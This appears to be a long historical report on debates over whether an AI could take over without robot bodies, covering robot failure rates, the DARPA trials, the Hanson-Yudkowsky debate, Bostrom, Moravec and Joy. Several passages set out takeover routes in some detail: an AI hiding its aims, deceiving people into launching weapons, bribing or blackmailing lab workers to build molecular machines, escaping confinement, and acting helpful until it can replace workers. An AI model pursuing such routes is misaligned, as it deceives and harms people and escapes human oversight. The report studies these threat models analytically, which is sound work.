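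Nuclear weapons were the exception. People have to turn the keys, but they get their information from computers at every stage, and those computers could give them false information. Some people would ignore a false order to launch, but others would obey it. With this example Munroe gave up the second premise of the hands claim, since a machine could get the keys turned by deceiving the people who hold them. His remaining hope was that machines that wanted to replace people, and not merely kill them, would have to survive the attack themselves, and nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that wreck electronics.

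Wilson's *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* was also a joke, but its target was robots' poor perception. Schneier (2006), a security expert's blog post with the same title, includes a few of the book's tips. They recommend hiding near waterfalls or street traffic to confuse a robot's sensors, smearing yourself with mud to mask your body heat, and putting stones in your shoes to disguise your walk. The tips assume that the robots have working legs and weapons but perceive poorly. Wilson had just spent years trying to make robots perceive things, which may explain this focus.

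None of those tips concerns fuel or spare parts, but Schneier's readers soon raised such problems. One estimated from his iPod that a robot's batteries would last seven or eight hours at most. Another replied that humans need fuel too, and that designers would probably make the robots harder to disrupt. A third predicted that the robots would seize the "refuelling infrastructure" first. Three weeks later, someone proposed making such machines depend on humans for reproduction, so that violent ones would die out. People were therefore making the upkeep and factory claims by February 2006, at least as jokes, though their occupations are mostly unknown.

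### Whose word is "infrastructure"?

No roboticist seems to have written before 2015 of "infrastructure" as something an AI would need in a takeover, though a longer search might find an example. Munroe did not use the word at all. But among the safety writers, Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of an AI seeking "rapid infrastructure", and Bostrom's 2012 paper discussed agents that cannot easily turn raw matter into useful infrastructure.

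Field roboticists used "infrastructure" differently. A slide in Wyland's *Consulting in Field Robotics* (2011) has the line "Robots Need Minimal Infrastructure", followed by a comparison of cars, trucks and planes with trains. A train can go only where someone has laid track, while a truck needs much less. Infrastructure in this sense is whatever people must prepare before the robot arrives, and a good field robot needs little of it. Wyland's list of possible jobs includes maintaining remote machinery in the wilderness, at sea and in space, work that, under the upkeep claim, would need people.

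The phrase "infrastructure argument" covers several complaints that people who knew robots made separately. They had plenty of evidence that robots fell over, ran out of battery and were stopped by closed doors.

### Eight hours between failures

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida measured how often mobile robots broke down. They wanted robots that rescue teams and soldiers could rely on, and were not writing about takeover. Their 2003 paper, *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. The mean time between failures was 8 hours, and the robots were fit for use less than 50% of the time.

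If an army's robots had a mean time between failures of 8 hours, few would last a day without repair. If failures are equally likely at every moment, the chance that a robot runs for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time between failures. For 24 hours and a mean of 8 hours, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. Of 1,000 robots that set out at noon, about 50 would still be running without repair at noon the next day, and two or three a day later.

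Robots did better in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004), which used three years of data from 15 robots and found a mean of 24 hours between failures and an availability of 54%. By the same formula, about 370 of the 1,000 robots would still be running after a day, and about one after a week. But the times between failures varied so widely that Carlson and colleagues warned against using their averages to predict future failures. The calculation therefore shows the size of the problem but does not predict how long any particular robot will run.

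Other robots in the field were about as unreliable. In *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) combined ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles, including the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center, and found mean times between failures of 6 to 20 hours. In one study, robots failed 35 times in 32 days. Common causes were unstable control systems, inadequate radio range, and bodies designed for too narrow a range of conditions.

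*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reported that people could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot in two of the studies it covered. In another study, 94% of the failures stopped the robot's task until the repair was complete. These figures support the upkeep claim more directly than the hands claim, since most of the broken robots needed a mechanic rather than a better design. Stephen Stancliff's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Planning to Fail*, says that before a brief demonstration, most mobile robots needed "teams of graduate students or staff engineers to coddle them". Anyone who had done that work would find it hard to imagine the robots attacking a city.

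Yet some machines of the same period were very dependable. Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced* reported that TALON robots worked through the whole search at the World Trade Center without a major repair, although crews decontaminated them twice a day. Stancliff noted that NASA's planetary rovers were highly reliable but very expensive. Factory robots appear to last far longer still. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, reported that manufacturers claimed 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. Even if the manufacturers exaggerated tenfold, the lower figure would be 4,000 hours, 500 times what Carlson and Murphy first found.

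Affordable robots often break down in rough places, but not every machine breaks down so often. A computer in an air-conditioned building is more like a factory robot than like a tracked vehicle on rubble. An AI running on such computers would still need electricity and replacement parts, but it would not stop within a day.

The 2015 Scientific American essay *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* missed this difference. It credited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier with observing that the time between failures had hardly changed in 40 years, and inferred that "a conquered human race need wait only until the next system crash". But one crash stops one machine. If ten computers fail independently and each is out of order half the time, all ten will be down together only about a thousandth of the time (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Copies therefore protect software well against crashes, provided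 that something eventually repairs the broken computers.

Robots might do some of that work themselves. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* found that, on an example mission, repairable robots with spare components did better than robots with whole spare robots in reserve. This weakens the upkeep claim but not the factory claim, because somebody has to make the components.

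### Sixteen robots at a speedway

The most public test of robot hands in the period took place on 20 and 21 December 2013 at a racetrack in Homestead, Florida, where DARPA had invited teams to show what robots could do in a disaster zone. The robots had to drive a vehicle and get out of it, cross rough ground, clear debris from a doorway, open doors, climb a ladder, cut through a wall, close valves and connect a fire hose. The Japanese company SCHAFT won with 27 of 32 points, and the second team scored 20 (DARPA, 2013).

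In the full results published in Vision Systems Design, the 16 teams averaged just under 10 points, and three scored nothing, including the one with NASA's humanoid Valkyrie. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* described spectators cheering when a robot finally took a step after standing still for five or ten minutes. Tethers caught the robots if they fell. For the next round, the programme's manager, Gill Pratt, wanted the robots to stay upright, survive a fall, and work without tethers by carrying better power systems.

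People also steered the robots. *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the MIT team's operator looked through the robot's cameras and marked an object, such as a valve, on a touchscreen. The robot matched the object to a stored template and worked out the motion for turning it. SCHAFT's operator steered more directly, in a style that the teams called puppeteering.

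The trials are better evidence for the hands claim than a test of autonomous robots would have been, because people operated the robots. When an autonomous robot fails to get through a door, its software may be to blame, and better AI might fix the problem. In Florida, people chose the door and decided how to approach it, and most of the robots still did badly, so a lack of intelligence was not the only problem. The comparison is imperfect because DARPA deliberately slowed the connection between operator and robot, a delay that an AI inside the robot would not have had. SCHAFT's lead also owed a good deal to its operator's skill, which suggests that a better mind gets more out of the same hardware.

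The trials were more encouraging on breakdowns. Pratt told Communications of the ACM that the hardware in the top half of the field had almost no failures. He had hoped one team would score half the points, and four did. But the robots' engineers were nearby, and the MIT team, which used a Boston Dynamics robot, was glad to be close to the company whenever something broke.

Seth Teller, one of that team's leaders, gave a reason for building robots in human shape: "The world is made for people." Doors, ladders and valves are designed for human bodies, so a machine replacing the staff of a power station would need something much like hands, unless it rebuilt the station first.

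The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had shown this in 2011. After the tsunami, Brooks's company iRobot donated six robots. Brooks later recalled in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* that the reactors had no digital monitoring, so nobody outside could tell what was happening in the buildings. The robots went in, opened doors with a long arm and sent back pictures of the pressure dials. An AI could not have obtained these readings through a network, however skilled it was, because the readings were not on one. When Brooks visited in April 2014, operators at laptops were still driving the robots, and about 6,000 people were working on the clean-up.

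Brooks drew a lesson about reliability from this. He thought most uses of AI could be unreliable because a person filled in whatever the system missed, but physical surroundings do not make up for a system's errors in this way. His point is close to the upkeep claim, though he was writing about robots at work, not about what would happen after a takeover.

Most public reactions to a video of robots falling over at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals included some remark that nobody needed to fear robot overlords yet. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* replied that the video hid how much the robots had improved since 2013.

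### Hanson's question about factories

Roboticists had little to say about the factory claim. Its best advocate before 2015 was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at Bostrom's institute. In late 2008 he debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

One of the posts quoted a 1999 essay in which Hanson accused futurists of expecting far too much self-sufficiency. He argued that a living cell makes most of what it needs, and small tribes once did too, but modern people depend on trade more than they realise. Space enthusiasts imagined colonies that would supply all their own materials and energy. Such colonies would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica, but hardly anyone was interested in doing so.

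His post of 2 December 2008, "Whither Manufacturing?", applied this to the home-sized factories people imagined for the future. Production does not always become more local, because large plants are often cheaper. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows roughly with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area. Doubling the plant's length, width and height gives eight times the output for four times the cost, so each unit costs half as much. Hanson added that manufacturers often do not know how they achieve the quality they do, and that they rely on expensive, intelligent workers because they do not know how to automate everything.

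In the comments, he told Yudkowsky that when manufacturing is less local, it will be harder for a superintelligent AI to build the equipment for a takeover without anyone noticing.

Yudkowsky had already accepted much of this for existing technology. A week earlier he had written that someone who invents better software still needs Intel to make the chips and a utility company to supply the power. He thought that even the Soviet Union probably could not have taken over the world with a modern computer and its software sent back to 1950, because computing depends on a supply chain of chip factories. He also pointed out that self-replication comes in degrees, since a machine might make 99% of itself and still need one last expensive chip from somebody else.

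The two men therefore agreed that an AI restricted to ordinary industry would depend on other people's factories, but disagreed about whether it would stay restricted for long.

### Building without factories

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could bypass ordinary industry with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things from individual atoms and molecules. He described one possible route in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In this scenario, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold, which lets it design proteins that work as machine parts. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, then pays, blackmails or fools someone into receiving the vials and mixing them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, and the AI uses it to build successively better ones.

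He imagined the process taking about a week, which would feel like more than 19,000 years to an AI thinking a million times faster than a person. It would give the AI what he called "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale. An AI with this infrastructure "need not bother with marching robot armies".

Yudkowsky's route is the only reply of the period that would answer all three claims. The hired helper provides the first pair of hands. After that, atoms are readily available, identical spare parts, and self-copying machines need no mechanics or factories. Yudkowsky presented the route as his own idea and expected a much smarter mind to find a better one. More generally, he advised thinking of a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to take control of a computer and tries another path when one is blocked.

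This reply depends on whether the technology it assumes is feasible. When Hanson asked about undetected equipment, Yudkowsky answered that an AI with good social skills could find excuses or bribes to cover almost anything, and that laboratories already ordered their proteins from outside. Hanson doubted that a handful of proteins ordered by post would be enough. Yudkowsky asked why not, since ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are fairly general factories and can copy themselves. Hanson replied that a week-old AI would need to know a great deal to turn a few proteins into a small manufacturing industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. In the printed exchange, Yudkowsky's next comment is about how much computing power a mind requires.

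Hanson's doubt is more about knowledge than equipment, and something Yudkowsky had written the week before supports it. Yudkowsky thought that Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* described such machines in detail, had been properly cautious about everything except debugging. Drexler assumed that a faulty part would fail at once, visibly and without side effects, but real faults rarely happen that way. Yudkowsky also admitted that self-copying machines would not be enough to take over the world, because their owner would still need to design weapons or some other way to govern. A superintelligence might do all that in a week, but that figure is a guess. Software can now predict the shapes of most proteins, which solves part of the first step, but nobody has built the general-purpose molecular factory at the end of the process.

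### Borrowing other people's hands

A takeover through people and networks would not require new physics. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI that conceals its aims while it prepares. If its makers have confined it, it might persuade them to give it internet access, or hack its way out. He also repeated Yudkowsky's scenario of ordering DNA by mail. But he thought an AI could also gain power without inventing a weapon, by hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets, distorting the information people receive, or hacking existing weapons. He thought these methods might be needlessly slow compared with building its own infrastructure.

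Bostrom rejects the second premise of the hands claim by describing how software can act through people. It can pay them, deceive them or give them orders that appear to come from a superior, so the clumsiness of the robots in Florida doesn't affect his argument. The AI researcher Pat Hayes said that a system that only answers questions has no means to act, but its readers may do what it suggests.

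The same routes are an answer to the claims about upkeep and factories only while people keep working. An AI that controls a government or owns a large company can buy electricity and order chips. It need not start with much money. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might take over badly defended computers, or rent an enormous amount of computing power and use half of it to earn the rent.

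An AI that wanted people out of the way would first have to replace the electricians, truck drivers and chip factory staff it relied on. Its dependence on them would delay this without ruling it out. Omohundro's reasoning about survival implies that a system with long-term plans would look after these workers until it could do without them.

The upkeep claim is therefore less comforting than it looks. An AI that depends on people has good reason to be helpful whatever its goals are, so its helpfulness would not reveal those goals, which is the problem in Bostrom's treacherous turn. But replacing the human workforce would take an enormous programme of robot building, which people could see and might be able to stop. A takeover that required such a programme would give much more warning than one that took a week in a laboratory.

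### The dispute since 2014

Yoshua Bengio, one of the machine learning researchers whose work led to modern AI, has adopted the argument that an AI could use people as its hands. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which ChatGPT prompted him to write, argued that an AI could be dangerous if it mastered "language but not robotics". It could form emotional bonds with people, manipulate them and pay them to act. Organised criminals would probably carry out well-paid jobs without learning that an AI was paying. This responds to the claim that an AI would need hands, but it does not explain who would run the power stations after a takeover. The idea of an AI breaking into other people's networks is also no longer only hypothetical, because in 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' real computer systems during tests.

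Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, examined the physical side in more detail and reported the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

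Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. If it could evade international monitoring, it might also make the planet too hot for people to survive by having a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases manufactured.

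Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to set extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without people, because causing extinction would take further work after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer nevertheless thought it plausible that someone could build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

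The list is a more exact version of the old objections. It replaces the hands claim with control of physical systems and human help. The upkeep claim was that an AI could not carry on alone, and the list includes that ability. But Vermeer's standard was the death of every human being, which is much harder to achieve than takeover. An AI that kept people alive and working for it would not need to carry on without them, because they could go on repairing its machines.

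## Roboticists who expected machines to surpass humans

Hans Moravec knew how badly robots worked because he had spent most of the 1970s trying to get one, the Stanford Cart, across a room. Brooks later used the Cart as an example of what was wrong with the field. By 1979 it reached its goal three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, the writer Charles Platt compared Moravec's chuckle at this to a father's at his baby's first steps.

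Despite his experience with failing robots, Moravec expected robots to be as intelligent as people by 2040 and to displace them some time afterwards. He blamed the Cart's slowness mainly on its computer, and computers were improving quickly.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only a few theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled finding that a mainframe could not do even simple stereo vision in real time. He set out to estimate how much computing a brain does.

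The eye gave him a conversion rate. The retina detects edges and movement before passing signals to the rest of the brain, and robot vision programs do a similar job, so he could compare the two. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), set out the calculation:

1. The retina covers about a million small regions of the image and makes about 10 detections a second in each, or 10 million detections a second.
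2. Efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 million × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain weighs 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much.
4. Matching the brain takes 1,000 × 75,000 = 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

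A personal computer of 1999 was about a million times too weak, a gap of about 20 doublings. Computing power at a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. At those rates, 20 doublings would take 20, 30 or 40 years, and Moravec allowed 30 or 40.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina, and other ways of comparing the two give very different answers. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of Moravec's book *Robot*, gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, but puts the ratio of their volumes at about 100,000. The neuron ratio implies 1 trillion instructions a second for the brain, and the volume ratio implies 100 trillion. Moravec's own estimates covered the same range, from 1 trillion in the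 1970s to 10 trillion in *Mind Children* and 100 trillion in *Robot*. He used volume in *Robot* because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Errors of this size made little difference to Moravec's dates. If computers double in power every 18 months, needing ten times as much power delays the date by only about five years. In *Robot* he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, can do about 80 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. His hardware forecast was very good, although operations on a graphics card are not quite the same as the instructions he was counting.

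Hardware is not the same as intelligence. Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots had as much computing power as an animal's whole brain and still could not do something the animal does. Brains would then have some ability that computers lack, and scientists would have to find it. He saw no evidence for a missing principle like Brooks's "juice".

### Beef Stroganoff in four generations

Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animal intelligence about 10 million times faster. He changed the figures from one article to the next. These are the computing speeds he gave in 1999, with the dates he gave Platt:

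| Generation | Expected by | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 | Lizard | Runs a separate program for each chore |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearses its actions in a simulation |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million | Human | Reasons and generalises |

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) imagined four generations of robots making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. The first bangs its elbow whenever it chops the beef, until its owner moves it or asks the software company for a fix. The second has programs that act like pain and pleasure. Each bang lowers the number attached to "chop with the right hand", and eventually the robot uses its left. The third practises first in a simulated kitchen, so its elbow hits only simulated cabinets. The fourth can also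 reason about what is in the simulation. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) thought the fourth kind of robot could take orders as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

He accepted much of the case for embodiment. He thought reasoning programs had solved about a millionth of the problem, and that machines that had to see and move would make the fastest progress on the rest. He also thought the meanings of words needed grounding in physical experience, but that machines could copy this grounding from one another. Robots would use their experience to correct the simulators, which programs without bodies could then use too. Robot minds would sometimes "retire into large computers" to think. If he was right, somebody has to build robots, but a machine that outwits people does not have to be a robot.

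Moravec also thought the physical obstacles were temporary. In 1991 mobile robots built for human-sized spaces weighed hundreds of pounds, about a third of which was lead-acid batteries. Lighter batteries could cut that portion by half or more, stronger magnets could halve the weight of the motors, and composite materials could reduce the structure to a quarter of its weight. If a 450-pound robot's weight were divided equally among batteries, motors and structure, these changes would bring it down to about 190 pounds, close to the weight of a large man. By 1999 Moravec was writing that arms good enough for manual work already existed, but that nobody could build the brain.

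He was equally hopeful about reliability. Factory owners had rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs, but he thought they would accept a robot that went six months without such an accident. Research robots in 2000 got lost or stuck about once a day, and he expected three-dimensional maps to lengthen that interval to months. A better computer can prevent these navigation failures, but it cannot prevent many of the breakdowns that Carlson and Murphy counted.

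So far, the abilities Moravec predicted have arrived in a different order. He expected useful robots first, but nobody yet sells the first-generation robot he predicted by 2010, which could do almost any simple chore. Meanwhile, cheap computers have nearly reached the power he assigned to the fourth generation, and programs without bodies now reason, write software and prove theorems. Moravec might have foreseen this from his own paradox, which holds that reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement.

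### Companies without people

Moravec envisioned a takeover in which machines would succeed humans, starting with ordinary business. A company would automate its assembly line, then its bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally its management. People would live on taxes paid by these companies. Governments could arrange this by lowering the retirement age until everyone was entitled to a pension from birth.

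Voters would stay in charge at first, because robots would have no vote and engineers could build them to enjoy serving. Each company would have a powerful planning system, but much simpler modules would set its goals. People could write their laws into those modules, perhaps including all of corporate law. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that broke the rules.

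Moravec thought this could go wrong in several ways. Companies might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, and an accident or human malice might produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence. Companies competing for customers would learn to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". When Platt objected that the system seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Much of this resembles the loss of control that Omohundro and Bostrom later described. But Moravec expected a period of tuning to correct the companies' misreadings of their laws, which would not work against Bostrom's treacherous turn.

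Moravec expected high taxes and safety rules to push the companies' research into space. A small colony of robots on an asteroid could use sunlight and local ores to build whatever it needed, including more robots. If its parent company on Earth then failed, nobody would supervise it. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines would compete, use up the nearby materials and eventually want the Earth. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gave a harsher forecast, in which any being that could not keep up with its neighbours was likely to be eaten. It said this might become routine for people who stayed on Earth too long.

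*Robot* described a quicker route that did not require space travel. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He compared this to what happened after a land bridge joined North and South America, when northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Taxes and regulation might protect people from the robot industries, perhaps for a long time.

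The objections about hands, upkeep and factories also don't apply to Moravec's companies. Hanson doubted that an AI could build its own industrial base without anyone noticing. In Moravec's account, this happens in full view and without objection, because customers buy the robots and owners automate the factories to save money. By the time machines could do without people, people would already have given them every job that mattered.

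### Children of the mind

Moravec welcomed this future because he considered intelligent robots our children in the sense that mattered most to him, as heirs to human culture. He argued that humans have two kinds of heredity, a biological one carried in DNA and a cultural one passed on through example, language, books and machines. He thought that culture already held far more information, and that robots would carry it on without human bodies. "The robots will be a continuation of us", he told Platt, and he said they would no more cause our extinction than any new generation does.

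He had other reasons as well. He thought an ice age, an unstable sun or a large comet might make the Earth uninhabitable, and that only beings very different from us could survive. He thought people who did not want to be left behind could have a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer, while they were awake. He also expected the machines to re-create past people in simulations out of interest in their own origins. He did not think anyone could prevent machines from surpassing humans, and described people like himself as "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

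Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them, but they also hope the children will keep some of their values. Moravec's account gives reason to doubt that the robots would. He expected the abandoned companies in space to redesign themselves without human voters, and competition to determine which of their principles survived. He thought decency would survive because immortal machines with long memories would refuse to deal with cheats. This gives machines a reason to be honest with one another, but much less reason to be kind to humans, who would have almost nothing to trade.

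Some readers were appalled by the future Moravec described. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long review. Vinge praised Moravec, saying that he put other technological optimists to shame. Case (2000), reviewing *Robot* for applied mathematicians in *Progress in Robotics*, found little in the history of AI to support Moravec's thesis and doubted that the future he described would happen.

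### Bill Joy's warning

Most people who heard of Moravec's forecasts probably heard of them from Bill Joy, who was horrified. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted the passage about the marsupials and called it "a textbook dystopia". He accepted the timetable, writing that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which would be enough to make Moravec's ideas possible.

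Joy made two arguments. The first came from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which Joy had found quoted in a book by Kurzweil. Kaczynski thought that people would hand one decision after another to machines because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Joy's second argument was that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that small groups could build them without rare materials or large factories.

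Joy's own career made him more worried. After 20 years of trying to make computers reliable, he thought that people overestimate their ability to design things, and that a plan to live alongside superior robots would probably go wrong too. Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at the University of California, drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In a letter published in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), she argued that Joy's apocalypse was a long way off because nobody had managed to write a word processor without bugs or land the latest probe safely on Mars. Both could be right, because Pournelle was writing about when powerful machines would arrive and Joy about what would happen once they did.

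The magazine printed dozens of letters, many from admirers. Rich Gold, a research manager at Xerox PARC, found robots "less worrisome" than genetic engineering. Michael Lyons, a company lawyer, made a version of the upkeep claim, writing that if a virus killed everyone tomorrow, biological evolution would continue but the evolution of computers would stop.

Moravec answered Joy in person at a Stanford symposium that April. According to the transcript, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he argued that societies develop defences much as bodies developed immune systems. If someone released an engineered disease, perhaps a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it. He put the chance of halting the technologies at "essentially zero", because they needed no special materials and each small improvement gave a company an advantage over its rivals. The immune system analogy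 may be a fair answer to the threat of terrorists with a virus, but nobody attacks anyone in Moravec's own story about the marsupials, so the defences would have nothing to detect.

Raj Reddy, who founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon where Moravec worked, said at a conference there in October 2000 that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. *Artificial Intelligentsia*, in Scientific American, reported his reason, which was that society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceeded human abilities. His objection was economic and did not concern robot hardware. Companies have since spent far more than that on AI, though much less of it on robots.

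A few months after Joy's essay appeared, Brooks (2000) published *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, which did not mention Joy. He pointed out that the best humanoid robots could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board. He already believed that machines could in principle have emotions, a view he later expressed to Salon, and he asked whether people would treat such robots fairly.

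Roboticists continued to use Joy's essay in their courses. An MIT robotics course included it in its debate materials in 2009, and Peter Stone put it on the reading list for a course in 2011.

### Kevin Warwick

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, published a similar warning three years before Joy. His laboratory was known for the Seven Dwarfs, small wheeled robots that learned by trial and error to move around without hitting things. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he imagined a world in 2050 where machines rule and keep some people as slaves.

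His main argument is that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species, that machines may soon become more intelligent than humans, and that machines will then dominate. The last step follows only if intelligence brings enough physical power to overcome resistance. Our own history with other animals makes this plausible, but humans already had hands to act with, and a machine might have no equivalent.

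Warwick thought that a creature's body and senses shape its intelligence, so a machine could surpass people without thinking as they do. He also regarded the limits of his own robots as temporary. Unlike Moravec, he did not want to be replaced, so he set out to join the machines by upgrading the human body, beginning with his own. In 1998 a doctor implanted a chip in his arm that opened doors for him, and in 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve in his arm, which let him control a robot hand across the Atlantic.

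Journalists loved this, and the website The Register named him "Captain Cyborg", but some colleagues were less pleased. When the Royal Institution chose him to give its televised Christmas lectures in 2000, the AI researcher Simon Colton complained that Warwick was not a spokesman for the field. Other people wrote in to defend the lectures. The quarrel was largely about publicity and did little to test his argument.

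### Hugo de Garis

Hugo de Garis is a borderline case as a roboticist, because he tried to build brains for robots and left the bodies to others. At a research laboratory near Kyoto in the 1990s, he used special hardware to evolve neural networks. He hoped to connect tens of millions of artificial neurons to a robot kitten that would show the public what his artificial brain could do.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicted a war over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of times more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would consider building them humanity's highest purpose, while "Terrans" would be ready to kill to prevent it, because the machines might one day kill people as casually as people swat mosquitoes. He expected the war to come late in the twenty-first century and kill billions of people. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but said he was torn.

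The objection that machines would depend on human infrastructure does not apply to the war de Garis predicted, since humans would fight it with their own weapons and factories. It would matter only if the Cosmists, who wanted to build superhuman machines, won. De Garis supposed that by then engineers could build computers out of single atoms, perhaps as large as an asteroid, so he too treated the physical limits as temporary. He did not consider a body very important to a superior mind.

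His forecasts interested documentary-makers more than roboticists. The kitten never became the showpiece he had promised, and his next employer, a private laboratory in Brussels, went bankrupt in 2001. This damaged his standing as an engineer, but the kitten's failure is poor evidence about his central forecast, which concerns human politics.

### Murray Shanahan

Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, is perhaps the best test of whether believing in embodiment leads to doubt, because he wrote a book defending it. *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) argues that thinking developed to help an animal with a body deal with the world, and that researchers should study minds accordingly. Much of this argument is compatible with Brooks's views.

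Yet Shanahan took the singularity seriously. In a 2012 paper, "Satori Before Singularity", he asked what a mind might be like if it were better than ours in kind and not only faster. He suggested that it might not divide the world into self and everything else, as humans do, and so might lack the self-interest that people fear in a machine. The safety writers would have answered that a machine can protect its goal without caring about itself.

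He gave a fuller account in *The Technological Singularity*, published in 2015, just after the period this report covers. He described two routes to human-level AI, copying a brain in software and engineering a mind from scratch, and thought either could lead to something more capable than people. He also discussed the danger that such a system might pursue a badly chosen goal by harmful means. He did not forecast a date for a takeover or claim that one was inevitable.

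Shanahan still believed in embodiment, but he accepted that the body could be virtual. A simulated body in a realistic simulated world could give an AI the experience it needed to understand objects and people, without motors that could burn out. Colleagues took him seriously. The makers of the film *Ex Machina* asked him for scientific advice, and the AI company DeepMind hired him in 2017.

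## What roboethics and human-robot interaction research counted as a risk

Moravec, Warwick and de Garis wrote books about machines surpassing people, but most roboticists who wrote about the dangers of their work focused on other risks. In 2004 Gianmarco Veruggio founded roboethics, a field for studying the dangers of robotics. He cited Bill Joy's warning, but he and his colleagues concentrated on care robots, armed robots, lost jobs and legal responsibility.

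### From Sanremo to Genoa

The First International Symposium on Roboethics was held in Sanremo, Italy, on 30 and 31 January 2004. The organisers' closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), lists speakers including Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robots, and Ron Arkin, who later took part in a workshop with Omohundro in Memphis. Talks on the second day covered medicine and help for disabled and elderly people.

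Two proposals came out of the closing discussion. Kazuo Tanie, president of the IEEE's robotics society, wanted the society to set up a committee on the subject. Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), offered a workshop.

The new IEEE committee met in Barcelona in April 2005, at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005), written for the occasion, starts with warnings from Joy and from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. Rotblat feared thinking computers and robots that could copy themselves. Veruggio called such questions "plausible and justified", but said people sometimes put them too dramatically.

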